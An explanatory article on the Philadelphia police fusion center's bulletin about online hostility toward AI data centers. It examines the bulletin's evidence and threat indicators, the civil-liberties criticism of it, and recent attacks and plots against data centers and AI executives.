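# Philadelphia police monitoring of social media posts against AI data centers

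## Fusion centers and the dispute over data centers near Philadelphia

On 1 June 2026 the news site The Intercept published a confidential police bulletin about AI data centers, large buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The bulletin came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center (the Center), an information-sharing office inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Its analysts warned that "domestic violent extremists" were likely interested in attacking data centers. According to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, the analysts relied on news reports and social media posts, and counted protest and criticism of utility bills among the signs of a growing threat.

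### What fusion centers do

The Center is a fusion center, a state or local office where police agencies pool information and share it with federal agencies. Most fusion centers opened in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reasoning was that agencies could predict and prevent terrorist attacks if they gathered information from many sources and spread it widely, according to *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), by Michael German, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Kaylana Mueller-Hsia of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. No single law created the network or defined its job. Many local agencies did not think terrorism threatened them enough to justify taking part, so the centers widened their mission, first to "all crimes" and then, as health agencies and private companies joined, to "all hazards". This wider mission largely explains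 how a dispute about zoning and electricity came to an intelligence office's attention.

Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, said in a statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security in February 2026 that there were 80 fusion centers, with more than 3,200 people working in them. The Department of Homeland Security's *2018 National Network of Fusion Centers Final Report* has the most recent breakdown of staff and funding. Law enforcement officials ran 59 of the 78 centers that took part in that year's assessment. Excluding federal personnel, 99% of the staff came from state and local agencies, and a little under half were analysts.

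The centers spent nearly $337 million that year, most of it on staff. States paid about 37%, the federal government 35%, mainly through grants, and local governments 27%. Federal money can matter more than its share suggests. In *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*, Mabin (2026) told the same House committee that federal grants helped set up the Kansas City fusion center and still sustained it. The federal government also gives the centers access to its databases and lends them officers, but it does not run the centers, and the Brennan Center argues that no federal body accepts responsibility for overseeing them.

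Fusion center analysts write bulletins from police records, tips or public sources, and may then post them on HSIN-Intel, a restricted Homeland Security system through which centers across the country share reports. Many centers also have a Homeland Security intelligence officer on site, who turns local information into federal intelligence reports and brings federal intelligence to local staff. *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026), a guide for health officials by the Department of Homeland Security and NACCHO, describes this arrangement. In 2018, centers produced 8,401 analytic reports and posted 1,711 of them, about a fifth, on HSIN-Intel. Many centers held reports back because they contained sensitive police information or because state law restricted sharing. The Center sent its data center bulletin through the national network,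 so police far from Philadelphia could read it.

Wide circulation helps when the information is good. Sena gave an example from the days before the 2026 Super Bowl. Analysts at the Sacramento fusion center found a man's online posts about flying a drone into the restricted airspace over the stadium. The man already had a conviction for doing so in 2017 and dropping objects from the drone. The analysts passed the lead to the fusion center covering the stadium, and police seized the drone.

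In a contrasting example from the Brennan Center, the Maine fusion center forwarded federal alerts to police departments in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The alerts described piles of bricks supposedly left around the country to fuel riots, a claim that came from a far-right social media account that spread conspiracy theories. Both cases began with a public post, but the Sacramento analysts had an identifiable person, a stated plan and a previous offense, while the Maine alerts had none of these.

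There is dispute over how often the network produces results of the first kind. KPBS's *State auditor will review law enforcement fusion centers in California* (2026) reports that a 2012 congressional investigation found the centers had not yielded useful counterterrorism intelligence. The California audit followed complaints from state lawmakers about transparency and oversight.

### The Center in Philadelphia

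The Center is at 20th and Johnston Streets in South Philadelphia. It took seven years and $20 million to create, according to Technical.ly's *Delaware Valley Intelligence Center opens*. Its partners at the opening included the Philadelphia police, the Amtrak police, the police of SEPTA (the regional transit authority), the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

*Fusion Center Locations and Contact Information*, an archived Homeland Security list, classifies the Philadelphia office as a "recognized" fusion center, the usual category for one that serves a large urban area. The state's "primary" center on the list is the Pennsylvania Criminal Intelligence Center, which the state police manage.

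The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's privacy policy describes the center's territory as twelve counties in four states. The policy mentions southeastern Pennsylvania, southern New Jersey and northern Delaware; the fourth state is presumably Maryland, whose northeastern corner adjoins the region. The Southeastern Pennsylvania Regional Task Force's *Homeland Security* lists five Pennsylvania counties as members of the task force: Bucks, Chester, Delaware, Montgomery and Philadelphia.

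The Center's Management Board consists of that regional task force, a working group on transit security, New Jersey's homeland security office and the Philadelphia Police Department. The board sets policy and appoints the director, who is responsible for daily operations and for enforcing the privacy rules. All four members work in policing or security, and none is an outside watchdog. Federal agencies have staff in the building but no seat of their own on the board. The Center may share its information with police at every level of government, other fusion centers, the public and, "as appropriate", private entities. Those entities could include companies that own or plan data centers, although The Intercept did not report that any company received the bulletin.

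### Labels in police intelligence reports

Federal agencies use "domestic violent extremist" for a person in the United States who seeks political or social goals through unlawful violence, without direction from a foreign terrorist group. The Intercept calls the term expansive, and it does cover different ideologies; the Center's analysts applied it to both white supremacists and anarchists. But the definition requires violence, so a person who only posts an angry meme about data centers does not meet it. To connect the post with the label, an analyst needs further reason to think that its author or a reader intends violence.

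A suspicious activity report is a record of behavior that an officer or member of the public thought might precede a crime. Police can keep one without meeting the "reasonable suspicion" standard, which requires specific facts linking a particular person or group to crime. The requirement is deliberately low because an odd event may become meaningful only alongside others, but this also lets in a lot of material that leads nowhere. Homeland Security reported that fusion centers vetted 71,558 tips and leads in 2018 and passed about half of them to other agencies. That year, 186 of the suspicious activity reports they submitted led the FBI to open an investigation or helped with an existing one.

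The Center marked its bulletin "for official use only", a label agencies put on unclassified documents that they want to keep among officials.

"Open-source information" means material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news stories, blogs and public social media posts. Police need no warrant to read it, and fusion centers read a lot of it. Monitoring open sources was one of their main tasks when they supported large public events in 2018. But public posts often lack context, such as the author's real name or location, or any hint of whether the author is joking.

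### Why people oppose data centers

Data centers range from the size of a closet to "hyperscale" buildings of more than 60,000 square feet with thousands of servers (Kariuki, 2026, *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?*). The growth of AI has raised demand for hyperscale centers, which cause most of the conflict.

Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported the polling company Gallup's first survey on the subject, which ran from 2 to 18 March 2026. Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the United States, and whether they felt so strongly or only somewhat. The answers came out heavily on one side:

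| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7% |
| Somewhat favor | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 23% |
| Strongly oppose | 48% |

Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. For comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

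The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* put opposition at 61% in the summer of 2026, up 12 percentage points since February and March. That implies about 49% in the earlier survey, taken in the same season in which Gallup measured 71%. Part of the gap may be because Gallup offered four answers with no neutral option, which may have pushed undecided people to choose a side. The exact level is uncertain, but on either measure more than 100 million adults are opposed.

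In April, Gallup asked a separate web panel for the reasons behind their views. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Many data centers use large amounts of water to cool their computers. Another 16% mentioned pollution, a category that included noise. About one in five worried about traffic, land use and other effects on local life. A similar share worried about costs, including higher utility bills and taxpayer funding for construction. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself.

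Opponents complain about bills because a large new customer may need new power lines and generating capacity, and a utility can spread the cost over everyone it serves. In 2026 the governors of Delaware and New Jersey both signed laws to keep data centers and utilities from passing such costs on to other customers, according to *‘Recipe for disaster’*, an article from WHYY, Philadelphia's public broadcaster. Opponents also object to the diesel generators that data centers keep in case the grid fails. Some developers plan gas turbines on site as well, and the exhaust from both can worsen respiratory disease.

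Supporters mostly cite the local economy. Two-thirds gave Gallup an economic reason; 55% named jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents told Gallup they would oppose a local data center, though Democrats were more likely to oppose it strongly (56%, compared with 39% of Republicans). Even among people who do not worry about the quality of the environment, 52% were opposed. Knowing that someone dislikes data centers therefore barely helps police find the few people who might set fire to one.

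### Proposals in the Philadelphia region

The Intercept reported roughly 16 data centers near Philadelphia. Developers had recently proposed three more, which The Intercept did not name, and the Center's analysts expected "significant pushback" against them.

By the summer of 2025, Amazon had committed to building $20 billion worth of data centers in Pennsylvania, including one in Bucks County, northeast of Philadelphia. Governor Josh Shapiro had praised the investment.

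In Montgomery County, northwest of Philadelphia, the developer Brian O'Neill pursued projects in two townships. His plan for Upper Merion called for five data centers totaling more than 4.6 million square feet. They would have averaged about 920,000 square feet each, about fifteen times the threshold for a hyperscale building. Gas turbines were to supply power, with diesel generators as backup. The township board rejected the plan in August 2026. In Plymouth Township, O'Neill proposed a single data center of 2 million square feet.

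Across the Delaware River, in Vineland, New Jersey, DataOne was developing a 300-megawatt data center for Nebius, a Dutch firm with a $17 billion contract to supply Microsoft. DataOne received stop-work notices after it began building a liquefied natural gas tank and fuel cells without the city's approval, and was later accused of running gas generators without a permit.

In September 2026, when Kariuki surveyed the city for the local news site Billy Penn, Philadelphia itself still had no hyperscale data centers, only older, smaller ones. Officials had identified two possible sites for one, city-owned land beside Northeast Philadelphia Airport and a former oil refinery in the southwest, but had received no proposal for either. The city also had no zoning rules specific to data centers.

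Much of the conflict therefore took place in the suburbs, before township boards that had to hear from the public. WHYY reported that residents worried about property values and quality of life repeatedly interrupted a hearing on O'Neill's project in Plymouth Township. The Center's analysts had listed "more disruptive First Amendment activity" as one sign of an increased threat, and a rowdy zoning hearing seems to fit that description.

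## The December 2025 bulletin and its evidence

The Center's analysts devoted about three pages of a 13-page document to AI data centers. The document appears to date from 4 December 2025 and has no named author, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media*. The section after the Center's pages seems to come from an organization in Oregon, so the document probably combines work from more than one office.

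The bulletin was one of scores of fusion center documents obtained by The Intercept, according to its article *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump’s NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (2026). Many of the documents dealt with mundane police business, such as new ways of stealing card details at cash machines. The bulletin alone does not show that the Center had a standing project on people who oppose data centers.

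The bulletin is very probably genuine, though it is unclear whether anyone has authenticated it. The Philadelphia Inquirer said in its news report that it could not independently verify the document. About a week later, in the Inquirer column *You hate data centers. They think you could be a terrorist*, Will Bunch wrote that the paper had "later confirmed" it, but he did not explain how. The police declined to discuss the bulletin, and neither outlet reported that they disputed it. They answered questions about it with a general defense of the Center's assessments, which would be strange if the document were forged.

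### The main judgment

The analysts mainly claimed that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, and that this interest posed physical and cyber threats to infrastructure around Philadelphia. They had "medium confidence" that data centers in the region could face such threats. American intelligence analysts use words like "likely" to express probability, and confidence levels to rate the evidence behind an estimate.

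The analysts also acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers in the area. They could still report medium confidence only because their claim was so modest. Almost any building has the potential to face a threat, and it is hard to think of an event that would have proved them wrong. For a police commander deciding whether to send officers to a particular site, the lack of specific information would have been more useful to know than the confidence level.

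Elsewhere the analysts went further than their central claim, which was about interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted them as assessing that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting of AI data centers" to disable them. The word "escalate" implies that extremists were already targeting the centers.

For the longer term, the analysts expected extremists to use "cyber capabilities" and to exploit data centers for information or financial gain. None of the posts that reporters have described is about hacking. The federal definition of a domestic violent extremist requires a political or social goal, so theft for profit fits it poorly unless the thieves meant to use the money for such a goal.

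The analysts listed their sources as "online news articles, a journal article, and DHS open-source information reports" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security). They did not list informants, interviews, police case files or social media, although they discussed several social media posts and reproduced at least one meme.

It is not entirely clear who did the searching. At least one of the online discussions in the bulletin reached the analysts through a Homeland Security report. Other items came from a Philadelphia blog and a local Facebook account, which local analysts are more likely to have found themselves. The Intercept wrote that the Center "combed through" internet comments, which may be right, but the reported evidence does not show how much of the searching was done in Philadelphia.

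### The posts

The analysts wrote that one unnamed internet user had "indicated a desire to 'burn down' data centers", but only the words "burn down" are the user's own. Neither news report says which data centers, if any, the user had in mind, and The Philadelphia Inquirer described the people behind the local posts as unidentified and only "purportedly" from the area. An analyst who had the whole post might have been able to tell whether it was a threat or a burst of temper, but the two quoted words are not enough to judge.

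An unsigned post on Philly Anti-Capitalist, a blog that the analysts called popular among "local anarchist extremist collectives", called in its title for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI". In the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, the Butlerian Jihad is a human revolt against intelligent computers. The post ended with "The time is now, the day is here, ATTACK! ATTACK! ATTACK!" A cartoon beside the post showed an old-fashioned computer with arrows sticking out of it.

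The post, read literally, calls for violence against property. But The Intercept reported that it had no target, and quoted a passage urging readers to smash "the screens that are brainwashing us". Most screens are in people's homes and pockets, so it was odd to cite the post as evidence of a threat to data centers.

The *Dune* reference does little to identify the author's politics. *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, an essay in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, describes people asking since 2021 when the real-life Butlerian Jihad would begin. The essay opposes the idea, but it was evidently familiar to an audience that has little in common with Philadelphia's anarchists.

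The analysts also included a meme from a local Facebook account about feeling "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure". The Intercept found other versions on Facebook and Instagram that were unrelated to any particular data center. People were passing the joke around, so sharing it is weak evidence of what the account's owner intended to do.

The comments under the meme deserve more attention because, according to the analysts, commenters discussed an Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". This is the only case in the reporting where anyone connected hostile talk to an identifiable site. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon was already building there in June 2025, next to the Susquehanna nuclear power plant. Police would have good reason to look at a discussion about attacking such a site.

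The news reports do not include the comments themselves, however. The phrase "potential target" comes from the bulletin, and the analysts could have used it to describe anything from a serious proposal to a joke, or a plan to picket the site.

The Amazon site's location is also a problem for a bulletin about the Philadelphia area. PhillyVoice put the site about 130 miles north of the city, in Luzerne County, far outside the Center's territory in southeastern Pennsylvania. The state police's fusion center would have been the more natural office to follow up on the comments. Nobody has reported whether the Philadelphia analysts passed them on separately.

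Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* described a second meme, in which the poster claimed to bring an explosives-and-gasoline "vibe" to AI data centers. The wording follows a common internet joke in which people claim to bring an unwelcome "vibe" to an occasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that users had expressed a desire to visit data centers with explosives. If the newspaper was paraphrasing this meme, it turned a joke into a statement of intent.

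The most detailed talk of violence was in a thread on an anonymous image board, which reached the analysts through a Homeland Security report. The first user asked how to "neutralize" an entire data center. Others suggested methods including fire, explosives and a toxic chemical, and the users then discussed how to avoid getting caught. Gizmodo, which dismissed most of the posts as venting, conceded that this thread would be harder to defend in court.

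Analysts could reasonably report the thread, but it is weak evidence for this bulletin because it had no reported connection with Philadelphia and its opening question was about data centers in general. Some suggestions were also fanciful. The Intercept compared one, an electromagnetic pulse weapon, to something from a science fiction film.

The analysts wrote that online users had recently discussed tactics ranging from "simple swatting and hoax threats" to arson and even "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" material. (Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to someone's address.) The mention of nuclear material attracted ridicule, but it may just reflect standard terminology. Security agencies use the four words as a single category, and a suggestion to use a toxic chemical would be enough to put a discussion in it. In that case, the analysts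 probably had a source for "chemical" and included the other three words out of habit. Someone who read only the bulletin would still have gotten an exaggerated idea of what people were discussing.

Finally, the analysts wrote that white supremacists and "nihilistic violent extremists" had agitated online against data centers. The FBI uses the second term for people drawn to violence by a general hatred of society. The Intercept gave no examples of these posts and did not report that any mentioned a local site, so readers cannot judge how serious they were.

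It is not surprising that such groups dislike data centers. Gallup found three months later that about seven in ten Americans oppose having one nearby, so every political movement will include people who do. The dislike becomes useful to police when it comes with some sign of preparation. Unlike the drone case in Sacramento, none of the reported items linked an identifiable person to a place and a plan. The comments about Berwick had a place and the image-board thread had methods, but nothing in the reporting suggests that the same people were involved in both. Whether such talk tends to come before attacks is a separate question, which depends on the record of actual attacks.

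### The three proposed data centers

The analysts warned of "significant pushback" against three newly proposed data centers near Philadelphia. Reporters have not identified them. The likeliest candidates appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Human reporters explain why AI data centers are so controversial* (2025), a guide that came out on 23 November, eleven days before the bulletin. It has a list of three recent suburban proposals:

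- In Falls Township, Bucks County, Amazon was building a campus of 2 million square feet on the site of a former steel mill.
- In East Vincent Township, Chester County, a developer proposed a data center of 1.3 million square feet at the former Pennhurst State School and Hospital, now a Halloween attraction.
- Near Conshohocken, Montgomery County, Brian O'Neill wanted to build his Plymouth Township data center at another closed steel mill.

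The analysts had listed online news articles among their sources, so they may well have taken their three projects from coverage like this. But the match is imperfect, because Amazon's project in Falls Township was past the proposal stage. O'Neill's lawyer had also withdrawn the Conshohocken application on 17 November, and O'Neill did not resubmit the plan until April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

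There were other possibilities. The Center's region includes southern New Jersey, where DataOne was developing its site in Vineland. In October, the nonprofit news organization Spotlight PA (2025) cited a database listing 21 planned data centers in Pennsylvania alone, many of them in the northeast of the state.

If the Falls Township campus was one of the three, the comments about Berwick are a little more relevant, because the two Amazon sites belong to the same investment and someone angry enough to attack one might consider attacking the other. The analysts may have reasoned this way, though no quoted passage shows that they did.

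Meanwhile, the dispute in East Vincent was following a conventional course. On 3 December, the day before the bulletin's date, a lawyer for the owner of the Pennhurst site spoke to township officials about a proposed ordinance on data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the restrictions under discussion concerned building heights, buffers, lighting and the number of trees a developer could cut down.

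The township supervisors unanimously rejected the project in May 2026, after it had grown to 1.9 million square feet. Food & Water Watch's *East Vincent, PA Supervisors Unanimously Reject Data Center Proposal* (2026) attributes the decision to widespread community opposition. The group campaigns for restrictions on data centers and so has an interest in saying this, but the unanimous vote suggests that opponents had at least persuaded their own officials. Their opposition fits the plain meaning of "significant pushback" and took place at public meetings.

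### The indicators of an increased threat

The analysts then told police what to watch for. They listed four possible indicators of a greater threat in the short term:

| Indicator | Lawful or criminal |
|---|---|
| "More disruptive First Amendment activity" against AI data centers | Lawful in general, though some disruption, such as blocking a road, can be an offense |
| "Small acts of vandalism" | Criminal |
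| Online calls to boycott or protest local AI data centers | Lawful |
| "Extensive criticism of higher utility bills" that result from AI data centers | Lawful |

Vandalism is a sensible indicator because it shows that someone is already willing to break the law, and it leaves physical evidence for police to investigate. The other three are normal signs that a political campaign is gaining support.

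They were also poor signs of change, because they described things that were already happening. Neighbors were rallying against several of the proposals when The Philadelphia Inquirer published its guide in November, and the guide included a section on electric bills. A survey that the newspaper reported two weeks after the bulletin found that 42% of Pennsylvanians would oppose a data center in their area. With that many opponents, criticism of utility bills will grow whenever the bills rise. An officer who applied the list as written would have concluded that the threat was rising in almost every township with a contested project, whether or not anyone there was planning an attack.

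The analysts listed likely protests as signs of an increased threat in a bulletin about violent extremists. The quoted passage gives no threshold for "extensive" and doesn't tell officers to combine the signs. The analysts may still have meant an unusual surge in activity, since they wrote "more disruptive" and "extensive", and they may have expected officers to look for several indicators together, including vandalism. Police do need to know about large protests in advance, if only to manage traffic and keep rival groups apart, but the analysts could have described likely protests in a separate note on crowds and traffic.

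Some coverage confused this list with the posts the analysts had collected. In *Thought-Crime in Philly*, for instance, Nikshep Myle wrote that police were flagging *Dune* memes and jokes about AI as "domestic terrorism indicators".

 The memes were part of the evidence for the main judgment, and they do not appear among the four indicators.

In the bulletin, the analysts used the phrase "First Amendment activity" in a forecast about protest. They did not apply it to every post they collected, though a reader could take it that way from the headline of The Intercept's article. Most of the posts that reporters have described mention sabotage, arson or some other attack, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the analysts also noted local users' criticism of data centers on environmental and economic grounds.

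Even when read correctly, the list gave officers a reason to watch lawful speech, though it did not order them to. To notice an increase in boycott calls or complaints about bills, police have to pay attention to both.

### The police statement and Paul Hetznecker's criticism

Sgt. Eric Gripp, a spokesperson for the Philadelphia Police Department, would not comment on the bulletin, but said in a statement that the Center respects people's right to express opinions and protest peacefully. He said its assessments are meant to provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize lawful activity or protected speech "as criminal conduct". He also said the Center's officers routinely analyze publicly available information to identify threats to infrastructure, businesses, major events and communities, and share their findings with other agencies.

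Paul Hetznecker, a longtime civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected to associating ordinary opponents of data centers with terrorists. He told The Intercept that people were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns", and that the analysts had presented protected activity as a breeding ground for "something more sinister".

Hetznecker complained that the analysts had treated lawful speech as a warning sign. Gripp's statement does not really answer this, because they could do so without calling the speech a crime. The list of indicators supports Hetznecker's complaint.

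The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Philadelphia police have spoken openly about monitoring social media to prevent looting, illegal car meetups and shootings. People who organize a car meetup have to tell others when and where to come, and police can act on that information. But none of the reported posts about data centers included a date, and only the comments about Berwick included a place.

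Hetznecker's suggestion that police were trying to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all" is less well supported. He was reacting to the mention of nuclear material, and his doubts about the quality of the sources were reasonable. But the image-board users did discuss methods of attack and ways to escape detection, so the analysts had not invented the subject. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the bulletin was an effort to "demonize community opposition". That is a claim about motive, and the quoted passages could be explained equally well by analysts having a topic to cover and very little information about it.

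Hetznecker also expected police to pay closer attention to people who raise concerns about data centers, and he hoped this would not chill public debate. Karen Feridun, who founded the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, told Bunch that activists saw the monitoring as an attempt to intimidate them. She predicted that it would make them louder. Neither she nor Hetznecker described a case in which an officer had questioned someone over a post about data centers.

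### What remains unknown about the monitoring

Gripp declined to say whether police were still monitoring online discussion of data centers. The public also does not know when the monitoring began or how many posts the analysts read. The three-page bulletin would probably look much the same whether analysts had run searches for months or one analyst had spent an afternoon gathering material.

No reporting shows that police opened a file on any named person because of a post about data centers. Myle cited no record to support the suggestion that a sarcastic post "might now live in a police database" with an extremist label attached. Some posts do appear in a police document that went to agencies around the country. The blog post in it had no named author, and news reports describe the other users as unnamed or unidentified. The analysts could have looked up the owner of the local Facebook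 account, but no outlet has reported that they did.

The absence of such reports is only modestly reassuring, since files of this kind are confidential and the bulletin itself stayed out of public view for six months. The Center's privacy policy governs whether it could have kept records on the people who wrote these posts, and the courts would decide whether the posts are protected speech.

There is also no public information about what the recipients did. Police elsewhere may have increased patrols around data centers, started watching local opposition groups, or deleted the email. If the commenters near Berwick had been serious, the most useful response would have been to call the state police or Amazon's security staff, and nobody has reported whether anyone did.

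## Attacks and plots linked to data centers and AI

Police have reason to consider attacks on data centers. In 2021, a Texas man plotted to blow one up. In April 2026, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center, and four days later a man allegedly firebombed the home of an AI executive. In June, a man allegedly took a homemade bomb into a substation that powers data centers in Arizona. Data centers are large and easy to find, the officials who approve them live at ordinary addresses, and one person can do serious harm. The Texas case is also a reason for police not to ignore online talk, because a stranger noticed the plotter's public posts and passed them on, and the FBI arrested him before he had a working explosive.

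### Seth Pendley's plot in 2021

In January 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls, told a confidential source that he planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. A month later he sent the source a list of possible targets and said he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He later drew a map of the site and explained how he would disguise his car, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. The source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. On 8 April Pendley loaded what he thought were bombs into his car, and agents arrested him. He pleaded guilty in June to a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years. He was in prison at Terre Haute, Indiana, in the spring of 2026, according to Klippenstein's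 *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*.

Pendley believed that the servers he wanted to destroy were used by the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. He hoped to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship. None of his reported statements is about AI, water or electricity bills. The case is good evidence that a data center can attract an attacker, but police can learn very little from it about people who object to having one nearby.

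The Dallas Observer's *Wichita Falls Militia Supporter Pleads Guilty* reports that he first posted publicly on MyMilitia.com, a far-right forum, where he told members he had traveled to Washington for the Capitol riot of 6 January. Someone who saw the posts passed them on. The posts it describes are about the riot. He shared the data center plan in private conversations with the source, and in the Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, prosecutors gave much of the credit to undercover agents. Investigators had reason to look at him because of a public post, but their case came from the target list, the map and his attempt to get explosives.

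It is unclear how far Pendley would have gotten alone, since the source offered to help him find C4, a powerful explosive. But he had made some preparations himself. Agents who searched his home found flashcards about the attack, wigs, masks and a pistol painted to look like a toy.

### The shooting at Ron Gibson's home

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody shot at the front door of Ron Gibson's home while Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Neither was hurt. A note left at the house read "No data centers". Most accounts report 13 shots, though Gibson said there were at least 15 in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reports that some of the bullets landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays.

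Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data center in Gibson's district. Gibson publicly supported the project. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood that had already suffered industrial pollution, had protested for months and packed the meeting before the vote.

The note is the only public evidence of a motive. Police described the shooting as "isolated" and "targeted", and the FBI helped to investigate. No one had been arrested by 24 October, when the Brazilian magazine Exame summarized research on anti-AI violence in *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, wrote that many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project but "only one took violent action". It is reasonable to guess that the shooter was a constituent,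 but police have not named a suspect, so nobody can say whether the shooter lived in the district or posted anything beforehand.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man used a chair to hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. He told security staff that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", according to the criminal complaint described in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who was carrying kerosene and more incendiary devices. Neither attack injured anyone.

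Moreno-Gama also had a document with him about "our impending extinction" caused by AI. In a part titled "Your Last Warning", he called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. None of the reported extracts is about data centers.

State prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which carry 19 years to life. The federal charges are possession of an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He has pleaded not guilty in both cases. His public defender blamed a mental health crisis and said the defendant had advocated "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

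In June, San Francisco police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No verdict has been reported.

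Moreno-Gama left more of a public record online than anyone else accused in 2026. Two years earlier, he had been active on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. PauseAI condemned the attack. He also wrote online essays about extinction and used the Instagram name "butlerian_jihadist", according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026).

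The name refers to the same episode in *Dune* as the blog post that the Philadelphia analysts had cited four months earlier, which is the most striking point in their favor. The shared reference would not have helped police much, though, because most people who use it are presumably just fans or critics of AI.

Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested on a podcast "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The remark deserved more attention. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, considers it a fairly explicit call for violence. But Moreno-Gama was speaking about chief executives in general, and there is no report that he mentioned a date or a plan. The names and addresses would have resolved the doubt, but police found them only when they arrested him.

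### The Mesa substation and other incidents

On 21 June 2026 Xander McLendon, 23, allegedly broke into a substation in Mesa, Arizona, and tried to put an improvised explosive device on a circuit breaker. The substation belongs to the utility Salt River Project and serves data centers in a nearby technology park. The device went off, severely burning McLendon, and the explosion and fire caused about $150,000 in damage. He called 911, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). A grand jury indicted him in October on five felony charges, including arson and burglary. In late November he was in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

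Among the known cases, this is the closest to a completed attack on an American data center, but it may not have been aimed at one. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*, a Mesa detective said the motive was "still unknown". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, published after the indictment, does not give a motive either. People also damage substations for reasons unrelated to data centers, and no report has described any posts by McLendon.

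Other incidents have a looser connection:

- In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, announced her resignation during a dispute over a data center and cited death threats.
- In June the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones.
- In July members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands.

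All three appear in *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a briefing by The Soufan Center, a security research organization. The briefing lists concern about data centers' water use among the motives for the White House plot. Abrams describes a weaker link, citing an affidavit that says one suspect had been in contact with a group that held this grievance among others. On that account, data centers may have had very little to do with the plot.

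Local officials elsewhere have also been threatened, and people have been arrested at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). An arrest at a meeting is much less serious than a bombing, and officers may make one because a resident refuses to stop talking.

In Europe, saboteurs have mostly targeted power supplies. Lubrano reports that the group Vulkangruppe burned cables in Berlin early in 2026, leaving thousands of people without electricity. He also reports that an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, in April, cutting power to arms factories. He treats both as anti-technology violence, a broader category than opposition to AI.

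Lubrano writes that researchers have yet to build a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks and have misclassified many of the ones they know about. This list may well be missing arsons or acts of sabotage at data centers, and a few of the incidents on it may turn out to have other causes.

### How often attackers give warning

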